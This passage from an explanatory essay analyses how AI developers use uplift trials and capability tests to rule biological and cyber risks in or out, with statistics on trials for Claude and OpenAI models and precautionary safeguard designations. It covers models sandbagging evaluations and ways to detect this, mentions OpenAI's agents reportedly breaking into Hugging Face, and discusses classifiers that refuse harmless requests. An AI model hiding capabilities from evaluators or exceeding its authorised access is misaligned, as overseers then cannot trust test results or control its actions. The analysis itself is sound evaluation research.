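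The theorem shows that perfect concealment is possible, not that any model practises it. It assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can work out the right imitation, which is difficult. A more perceptive evaluator can catch a model that imitates imperfectly. Mahran also discusses published findings that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose sandbagging. This method doesn't rely on the model answering sincerely.

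Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces a numerical upper bound on how badly a particular model will score on some measure of risk in a particular setting. The developer specifies the measure, builds a similar or easier task, gets the best performance it can out of the model, and extrapolates from that result. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 relies on the same idea when it says that if a model fails a rule-out test, the company can "confidently determine" that the model lacks a capability of concern.

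The two sides disagree less about misuse than their definitions suggest. Redwood Research wants to bound what a model can do in one setting, while Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can bound everything a model might do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, a developer only needs to get more out of the model than any attacker could. The developer has advantages, including access to versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators currently get enough out of models to meet this standard, especially when the attacker is a state, and they point out that the developer's advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. They think this reasoning fails for a model acting on its own, since it may use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

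A run of failures therefore rules out misuse only by attackers with a certain level of skill and equipment, and that level rises after release. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% without any change to the model. A developer that keeps an old model available has to repeat its tests as public tools improve, even if the model failed every test in the first round.

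## What can be concluded from a score close to the cutoff?

A model that fails every attempt is well below the cutoff. Models that do fairly well but score just short of it are harder to judge. The best-documented examples come from *uplift trials*, in which one group of people does a task with the model's help and a control group does it without. These trials resemble the feared harm more closely than a set of questions does, but participants are expensive, so the groups are small.

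### Claude Opus 4's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic hired outside participants and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic measures uplift by dividing the score with the model by the score without it, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

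Opus 4's score of 2.53 was therefore on the acceptable side of the 2.8 cutoff, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the lower biological threshold. It considered Sonnet 4's score of 1.70 low enough to rule this out.

No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper cutoff of 5 in this trial. The control group averaged 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so the highest possible uplift was 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. If that means a score of 80%, it corresponds to an uplift of 3.2 here.

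### An interval for a ratio

Both scores in the ratio are uncertain. For a score *A* with the model and a score *C* in the control group, with standard errors *a* and *c*, the relative standard error of the ratio is approximately:

*r* = √((*a*/*A*)² + (*c*/*C*)²)

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96*r*) to the ratio multiplied by the same number. It extends further above the ratio than below it, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise much further.

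Anthropic doesn't say what its "±" means. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, half the width of a 95% interval for the average, or the standard error of the average. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the control and Opus 4 averages each have a standard error of 13/√9, or 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control average and 7% of the Opus 4 average, which makes *r* about 0.19. The table gives the interval under each reading. Its last column gives the chance of a result at least as low as the observed one if the model's true uplift were exactly 2.8.

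| Model | Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for uplift | Chance of a result this low at a true uplift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2.53) | Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| Opus 4 | Half of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4 | Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |
| Sonnet 4 (1.70) | Standard deviation | 1.2 to 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4 | Half of a 95% interval | 0.95 to 3.0 | 5% |
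| Sonnet 4 | Standard error | 0.5 to 5.3 | 20% |

These ranges are slightly too narrow, because nine people give only a rough idea of how much individual scores vary.

The standard-error reading is unlikely. It would mean that the nine control scores had a standard deviation of 39 points, close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 that average 25. Most of the control participants would have to have scored near zero and a few near 100. But every participant in the trial made critical errors, so near-perfect scores are hard to believe.

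*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also gives a hint about which of the other two readings is right. It lists Opus 4's uplift as statistically significant and Sonnet 4's as not, meaning that chance alone could plausibly explain Sonnet 4's advantage over the control group. If "±" were a standard deviation, Sonnet 4's 17-point lead would be three standard errors, which is clearly significant. If it were half the width of a 95% interval, Sonnet 4's lead would be just under two standard errors and Opus 4's about four, which fits the labels better. The evidence is weak, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues don't explain how they decided what was significant.

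Opus 4's interval includes 2.8 however "±" is interpreted. Sonnet 4's interval excludes 2.8 only if "±" means a standard deviation, so the conclusion about Sonnet 4 is less secure than it looks.

### How little it takes to move the ratio

Under the standard-deviation reading, the control group accounts for 86% of the variance in Opus 4's ratio, because an error of a few points is a larger fraction of a 25% score than of a 63% score. If one control participant had scored 22.5 points lower, the control average would have fallen to 22.5% and Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8.

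When planning a trial, developers can work out which group to enlarge for a more precise result. Doubling the control group to 18 people would have narrowed Opus 4's interval to 1.9–3.3, while doubling the Opus 4 group would have barely changed it. The larger control group would also have made Sonnet 4's result more precise, because the company compared both models with the same control group.

The interval also doesn't account for errors that adding participants wouldn't reduce. Anthropic first reported an uplift of 2.1 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. With Deloitte's updated grading rubric, the figure fell to 1.53. If a different rubric raised Opus 4's uplift by the same factor, the result would be about 3.5.

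For Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. It planned further testing but didn't expect the determination to change. For the uplift to reach 2.8, people using the released version would have had to score 70% rather than 42%, a large jump between snapshots. A smaller improvement could still have put Sonnet 4 in the same uncertain position as Opus 4.

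### Three decision rules

The simplest rule compares the measured uplift, the *point estimate*, with the cutoff. Both models pass, since 2.53 and 1.70 are below 2.8. But a model whose true uplift is exactly 2.8 would pass about half the time, whether the trial had nine or nine hundred people per group, so the rule gives a developer no reason to run a larger trial.

A stricter rule requires the whole interval to lie below the cutoff. A model with a true uplift of 2.8 would then pass only about 2.5% of the time. Small trials produce wide intervals, so the developer has to gather enough evidence before it can conclude that a model is below the cutoff. Opus 4 fails this rule however "±" is read. Sonnet 4 passes if "±" is a standard deviation and narrowly fails if it is half the width of a 95% interval.

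A developer can also set a middle zone in which it tests further instead of clearing the model or declaring the capability present. Suppose, for illustration, that the zone extends 20% on each side of the cutoff, from 2.24 to 3.36. Opus 4's score would fall inside it and Sonnet 4's below it.

| Rule | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate below 2.8 | Cleared | Cleared |
| Whole 95% interval below 2.8 | Not cleared | Cleared only if "±" is a standard deviation |
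| More testing between 2.24 and 3.36 | More testing | Cleared |

Anthropic's decisions don't match the first rule. They match the second under one reading, and the third if the extra testing leaves Opus 4's status unresolved. But the company published no margin around 2.8, so a reader could not have predicted which scores it would treat as too close to the cutoff. Its two cutoffs leave a gap between 2.8 and 5, but Opus 4 scored below 2.8.

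The cautious decision was right for Opus 4. If officials considered all values of the uplift equally plausible on the logarithmic scale before the trial, the probability after it that Opus 4's true uplift exceeds 2.8 is 29% or 36% under the two likelier readings. Both are above the 5% limit in the earlier example, where a miss was 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

More testing would have been a slow way to establish that Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8. If its true uplift was 2.53, Anthropic would have needed roughly 190 to 440 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% error rate. For Sonnet 4, if its true uplift was 1.70, 9 to 20 per group would have been enough. A middle zone therefore needs a default rule for how to treat models that stay in it. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing while treating such a model as safe.

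Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for even more certainty, with at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, and propose *equivalence tests*, which check whether the effect lies within bounds set in advance. If the only concern is too much uplift, this means requiring the upper end of the interval to lie below the cutoff.

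### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1.97 against a cutoff of 2

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an even closer result, this time for its higher biological threshold. PhD-level experts wrote a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task, and Deloitte again designed the trial and the grading. Anthropic registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean the model helped more.

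With Claude Opus 4.5, participants scored 66.8% and made 5.8 critical failures on average, and the uplift was 1.97. In an earlier trial, the uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, with 8.36 critical failures, and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, with 9.57.

The published figures imply a control score of about 33.9%. If the control group had averaged half a percentage point less, the uplift would have reached the cutoff of 2 instead of 1.97. Anthropic doesn't report the group size or the spread of scores. If we assume ten people per group and a standard deviation of 13 points, the confidence interval for the uplift would be about 1.5 to 2.6, and a model with a true uplift of exactly 2 would produce a result of 1.97 or lower about 46% of the time. With these assumptions, the trial could hardly distinguish a model just below the cutoff from one just above it.

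Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5, whose uplift was 1.5% below the cutoff, had not reached the higher threshold, though it called the rule-out "less clear" than it would like. This judgment is hard to reconcile with the one on Opus 4, for which Anthropic could not rule out the lower threshold although the model's uplift was 10% below the cutoff.

The best defence of the rule-out is that the two cutoffs meant different things. Anthropic described the virology cutoffs as highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. By that standard, an average of 5.8 failures is still far from success. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on whether the uplift was 1.97 or 2.03, so the decision had to rest on the evidence about critical failures and the experts' other findings.

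### A lower cutoff for critical failures

Three months later, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the virology cutoff harder for a model to reach. The cutoff was now an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the possible 18, instead of fewer than 4.5. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it thought the new number better represented the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol.

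If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and independent of the others, about 0.6% of protocols would have no failures at the old cutoff, an average of 4.5 failures, compared with about 15% at the new cutoff of 1.8. Failures probably cluster among the weaker participants, so the real share of faultless protocols would be higher in both cases. The new cutoff therefore corresponds more closely to people producing protocols that might work, but the old one gave an earlier warning, which is useful when a trial is small and its result uncertain.

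Opus 4.6 would have stayed short of either cutoff, with an average of 6.6 critical failures. The same report also revises the figures for the earlier models:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 50% | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 52% | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 61% | 5.6 |

Opus 4.5's score had fallen from 66.8% to 61%, for reasons not given in the trial's description. That revision of almost six points is much larger than the one-point increase that would have brought the original uplift to 2.

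Groups with more days always scored higher and made fewer critical failures, so the table can't show that Opus 4.5 helped more than Opus 4.6. In its Opus 4.5 report, Anthropic accounted for this by comparing each group with a control group given the same amount of time. The cutoff for critical failures isn't based on such a comparison, so a longer trial can bring a model closer to it even if the model hasn't changed.

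The new cutoff changed the result for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two summaries of Anthropic's report on it, *Section 2* and *Claude Mythos Preview*, give an average of 4.3 critical failures with the model, and the second gives an average of 11.6 for an internet-only control group. An average of 4.3 is below the old cutoff of 4.5, so it would have triggered the warning, but it is well above the new cutoff of 1.8. Anthropic changed the cutoff before that model's results appeared, so it didn't do so to excuse a published failure. Still, when a developer replaces a cutoff, it should report results under both versions for at least one more model so that readers can tell whether the model or the standard has changed.

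### Significant uplift without full success

Anthropic used a different kind of rule in a second trial with Opus 4.6. It divided 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a control group, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological work. The registered warning sign required both that the model make a significant difference and that at least some participants succeed fully.

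People with the model scored about twice as high as the control group. Graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the second part of the condition was not met.

Requiring both parts makes sense for a rule-in, because a model can double a poor score without making anyone dangerous, and a few full successes mean little if the control group has them too. For a rule-out, a lack of full successes is weaker evidence. If ten people used the model and none succeeded, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failed attempts by a model.

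Anthropic also found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in this trial. With groups this small, that doesn't show the two models were equally helpful. An equivalence test would need a stated limit on how large a difference is acceptable, and probably many more participants.

### Small teams near the border for Mythos 5

By June 2026, the trials for Claude Mythos 5 were more elaborate, but the groups were no larger. In one, five teams of three developed scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the control group and described the overall uplift as moderate.

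Three people make a very weak control group. The 95% confidence interval for their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on each side, compared with 0.9 for the seven people who had the model. A comparison like this can't measure how much the model helped unless the effect is very large, though it can describe how the model helped.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached the higher threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to solve a problem in plant biology. Three teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

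Anthropic took this ranking as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is compatible with that, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialists and generalists were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it. The estimate of working days suggests a large speed-up, but it is based on the graders' judgment, not on comparison with a control group.

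Anthropic set no numerical cutoff for any of these three exercises, so there is no margin to calculate. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near the border of the higher threshold but had not crossed it, mainly because the model was weak at producing new ideas and at strategic judgment. Having no cutoff avoids the false precision of ruling a capability out at 1.97 and in at 2.01, but it also means that outsiders haven't been told what result would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

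Human-run tests have remained important since then. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, highlights Anthropic's reliance on them for the next model. Few other developers publish such trials. In a comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six, although Vaccaro and colleagues include older trials by OpenAI and Meta.

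### A larger trial in a real laboratory

All the trials described so far measured plans on paper, and a good plan may still fail when someone who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants and basic tasks. The trial found no sign of uplift, but the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. When a control group already succeeds at most tasks, a model has little room to help, so the trial could not show much about whether the model provides uplift.

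Hong and colleagues reported a much larger randomized trial in February 2026, with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, completing the laboratory workflow, 4 of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The uplift is 0.79, which on its face suggests that the models did not help.

But only nine people succeeded in total, and the precision of a ratio depends on the number of successes. The ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial of 153 people could not rule out an uplift larger than the 2.53 that Anthropic had measured for Opus 4. Graded plans give more information per person because every participant gets a score, whereas the laboratory trial's main outcome counts almost everyone as a failure.

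In a later analysis of results from the individual laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with both no help and a substantial benefit. It lies entirely below Anthropic's cutoff of 2.8, but Anthropic chose that number for scores on written plans, and there is no reason to think it marks the same level of danger in a laboratory.

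Moderate uplift at each task could also compound. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would make completing all three about 2.7 times as likely. The main outcome showed no such gain, but with nine successes the trial could easily have missed a gain of that size. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that the older models it tested did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of participants with a model still failed to complete the workflow.

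## What do developers do when they cannot rule a capability out?

When Anthropic was ready to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not settled whether the model had reached the lower biological threshold, so the company chose the stronger safeguards. In a *precautionary designation* like this one, the developer treats a model as if it had reached a threshold because the evidence can't show that it hasn't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions within three months.

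### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 required protection against determined misuse and sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons for the change. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some outside experts reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The weapons-planning trial was also inconclusive, with an uplift just under the cutoff. Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" but had not determined whether the model required it.

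The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful answers, at first only those related to biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored past conversations and paid outsiders to report *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get around all of a model's protections. It used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such large files takes long enough for someone to notice.

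The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards in place before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in running them. Opus 4 would therefore probably have received ASL-3 protections even with somewhat lower scores. The scores mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2.

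Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as wanting to "bias towards caution" when the risk was unclear. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he added.

### Who has to prove what

A precautionary designation gives a model stronger safeguards when tests are inconclusive. If the developer required proof of danger first, the model would keep its weaker safeguards. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply the higher safety level to any model that reached a threshold, and also to any model that it had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" one.

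The effect is largest on small tests. Suppose a true success rate of 50% marks the danger point, and whoever bears the burden of proof must meet it with a one-sided error rate of 5%. The table shows which scores would prove the capability absent, which would prove it present, and which would do neither.

| Tasks in the test | Absence shown | Neither shown | Presence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 1 solved | 2 to 8 solved | 9 to 10 solved |
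| 40 | 0 to 14 solved | 15 to 25 solved | 26 to 40 solved |
| 100 | 0 to 41 solved | 42 to 58 solved | 59 to 100 solved |

For any score in the middle column, the outcome depends on whether the developer must prove that the capability is present or that it is absent. With ten tasks, that includes any score from 20% to 80%. A developer that strengthens safeguards only on proof of danger can avoid the expense by testing very little. If it must prove the capability is absent, it can relax the safeguards only by testing more.

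Anthropic also acted early because it had found that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Waiting for an answer on Opus 4 would have meant postponing its release or releasing it with protections that might have been too weak.

It is less clear whether Anthropic was following its policy or going beyond it. Anthropic described the decision as proactive and wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But if Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold, the policy *required* ASL-3. The difference matters because a company can drop a voluntary precaution at any time but should keep a required one until it has evidence that the model is safe enough without it. In practice the difference depends on Anthropic because, as Perrigo points out, the company judges its own compliance and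 faces no outside penalty for a breach except damage to its reputation.

### Two more designations in the summer of 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use other tools on its own, as having High capability in biology. The company called its approach precautionary and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later, OpenAI recalled that before the launch, in June 2025, it had announced that its models were approaching the High level and had set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, more security controls and work with outside experts.

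Google DeepMind followed two weeks after the release of ChatGPT agent. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company calls its risk thresholds *critical capability levels* and sets *alert thresholds* a safety margin below them. An alert threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests of relevant knowledge, and specialists found its longer answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, at which it would give a poorly resourced actor significant help that substantially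 increased their ability to cause mass casualties. The company said it was "taking a precautionary approach". It added protections against dangerous answers, monitored use, and limited or disabled abusive accounts. Its security already met the standard that its policy recommended for the critical level.

Google DeepMind drew a firmer conclusion about cybersecurity, stating that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. The model did meet the cyber alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. In a set of simulated attacks, it solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. The Wilson range for 3 of 13 is 8% to 50%, so the hard challenges alone could rule out the critical level only if the cutoff were a success rate above 50%.

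Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. If every new flagship model reaches an alert threshold, the alert no longer helps the company decide which models need a closer look. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework lets the company change the alert threshold as part of its response to an alert, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still distant from the critical level. That makes sense if the old threshold was too low. But the company set the threshold to guard against its own uncertainty, and changing it after a model has reached it can remove that protection.

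The same framework added *tracked capability levels* for some risks that are significant but less than severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes them as triggering proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. They give the company an option between full safeguards and none. The rules for accepting risk still do not clearly address uncertainty. They cover models that the assessment indicates have reached a level and models that it indicates have not, but Deep Think's CBRN assessment indicated neither.

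### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI applied the approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out. In July, it treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both cybersecurity and biology. It ruled out the Critical level for cybersecurity because the models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't carry out the whole process on their own.

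OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical capability level for its next model, Astra. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". It published no scores, and SiliconANGLE noted that it didn't specify which condition Astra might meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

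OpenAI acted as though Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. Safeguards for a Critical model also apply during development, so the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training and tests.

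Some of the slowdown that month was due to a July incident that did not involve Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, and cites both the break-in and Astra as reasons for the wider effort. The 20% computing overhead mentioned earlier is a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors, not of its total computing. None of these figures measures the effect of the Astra designation alone.

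On 1 September, OpenAI announced, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems or their solutions in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in each.

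A few successes can show that a model has an ability, but the first condition refers to *many* systems. OpenAI described expert-led successes against two, so the rule-in depended partly on its judgment that they would generalise. Later results support that judgment. Astra succeeded in AISI's Zero Energy test, and Engadget notes that AISI had not planted a route through that network, unlike in its earlier tests. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it produced working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits. These are OpenAI's own figures, and specialised training may account for part of the improvement.

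The precaution on Astra therefore looks justified. If OpenAI had waited to confirm that the model was Critical, it would have developed it for another 25 days without the extra controls, although it would probably have introduced some of them anyway after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What the label can hide

A developer that says a model is "treated as High" has failed to show that the model lacks the capability, while one that says a model "has reached High" has evidence of the capability. The safeguards may be identical, so readers can distinguish the two cases only by the wording.

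OpenAI has not consistently distinguished between treating a model as having reached a level and assessing that it has. In July 2026 it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but a month later it described the model as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". For the models covered by its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI used the firmer wording throughout. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's determination that both models "meet" the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology. Unlike GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra also meets the High level in AI self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that does.

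OpenAI may have had good evidence for its firmer wording on biology. For cybersecurity, it explained what had changed between August and September. A similar explanation for biology would show readers when OpenAI went from suspecting the capability to finding it. Without one, a list of "High" models mixes models that have demonstrated a capability with models for which testing couldn't rule it out, and anyone who uses the list to track progress will think some abilities arrived earlier than the evidence shows.

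### How to reverse a designation

Anthropic said that it would continue to test Opus 4 and might return it to ASL-2, but it described different standards for requiring the stronger protections and for removing them. A model needs the protections unless it is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, but the company may remove them if it concludes that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. Anthropic could therefore remove the protections from a model slightly below the threshold, and its own policy would then seem to require it to restore them. To avoid this, reversing a designation should take as much evidence as avoiding one.

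The weapons-planning trial left a 29% to 36% chance that Opus 4's true uplift was above the cutoff. To lower that chance to the 5% limit used earlier, new evidence would have to be roughly 8 to 11 times as likely if the model is below the cutoff as if it is above.

One good test could provide this. Suppose a new test gives a reassuring result for 90% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result is nine times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, and it would reduce the probability to between 4% and 6%. This calculation holds only if the new test does not share the old one's weaknesses. If both used the same flawed grading rubric, for example, the second result would add much less.

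Adding trials after a bad result until one gives the desired answer inflates the error rate, so it would not justify reversing the designation. A developer should decide in advance which results would justify a reversal, and count the unfavourable results as well.

Developers also have little reason to pay for a decisive trial. By the time one is ready, the company has built the safeguards and usually has a newer model for which they matter more. In November 2025, Anthropic was already testing Claude Opus 4.5 against the higher biological threshold, so it mattered much less whether Opus 4 had reached the lower one. A temporary designation can therefore last indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it was correct.

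### Who bears the cost of caution

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects have legitimate reasons, so most of the conversations that even an accurate classifier stops are harmless. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 100,000 conversations is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Out of ten million conversations, it would catch 95 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 legitimate ones.

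Anthropic tried to limit this burden by blocking only a narrow range of content. It also lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some classifiers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that the monitoring might stop long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure of following instructions while staying safe. It did not say whether the CBRN precautions contributed to this.

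In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also reduce safety, because defenders use the same abilities as attackers. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla soon began releasing fixes, according to OpenAI. If a precaution keeps such a model from defenders, flaws like these stay unfixed for longer.

The calculation of when to be cautious should include this loss. If it triples the harm from a false alarm in the earlier example, officials should apply the stronger safeguards once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds about 14%, instead of 5%. Giving selected defenders access reduces the loss, which is a good argument for programmes like the one OpenAI uses to offer GPT-6 Cyber. But the developer chooses who counts as a defender, and small organisations may find it harder to qualify.

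### When the safeguards are not ready

Caution caused Anthropic relatively little disruption in May 2025 because the company had prepared. It could announce the designation and release Opus 4 on the same day. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect customers and was "trying to be proactively prepared". Anthropic argues that its policy creates a commercial incentive to build safeguards early, since a company without them would have to hold back its models.

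The same incentive can distort the judgment about the next threshold, which for Opus 4 was ASL-4. That level required defences against theft by states. Perrigo reports that Anthropic considered itself still vulnerable to state attackers and aimed to have the defences by the time it needed ASL-4. If Anthropic had concluded that it could not rule out a need for ASL-4, it could not have released Opus 4 under its own policy. It reported in one sentence that it had "determined" that the model did not require ASL-4.

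The test evidence for this second judgment was weaker than the firm wording suggests. Anthropic had found Opus 4's average on the creative-biology questions only weakly reassuring. The result of the virology trial for the higher threshold is more troubling. Opus 4's uplift was 9% below the cutoff that Anthropic later applied to Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic had considered an uplift 10% below the cutoff for the *lower* threshold too close to rule that threshold out.

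The number of critical failures points the other way, since people using Opus 4 in the virology trial made nearly twice as many as the cutoff of 4.5. Another reason to agree with Anthropic is that a model that may or may not help a novice seems unlikely to replace the world's best specialists. However, experts are better at discarding a model's bad suggestions, so a model might become useful to them first. Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. But it released the model after ruling out the higher threshold on the basis of weak tests and a plausible argument, even though it had refused to accept a similarly uncertain rule-out for the threshold below.

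OpenAI faced a similar question with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Its system card has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, and the company chose High. Mowshowitz observed slightly lower results on the High tests and a small net improvement on the Critical tests. He doubted that the models deserved the Critical label but was "not so confident that they don't", partly because a model might hide its abilities in tests. If OpenAI's officials also couldn't rule out the Critical level, the standard they applied to Astra in August would require them to treat GPT-6.2 as Critical in biology too.

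Mowshowitz was less worried because the models were already Critical in cybersecurity. That classification helps against theft, because stronger security for the weights covers all of a model's capabilities. It does much less to stop an ordinary user from asking about biology, because refusals and classifiers designed for cyberattacks don't cover biology questions.

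## What do developers rely on once a model passes the tests?

In May 2025, Anthropic asked four of its researchers whether Claude Opus 4 could completely replace a junior colleague. None thought it could. To rule out that the model had crossed the risk threshold, the company required only that fewer than half say yes.

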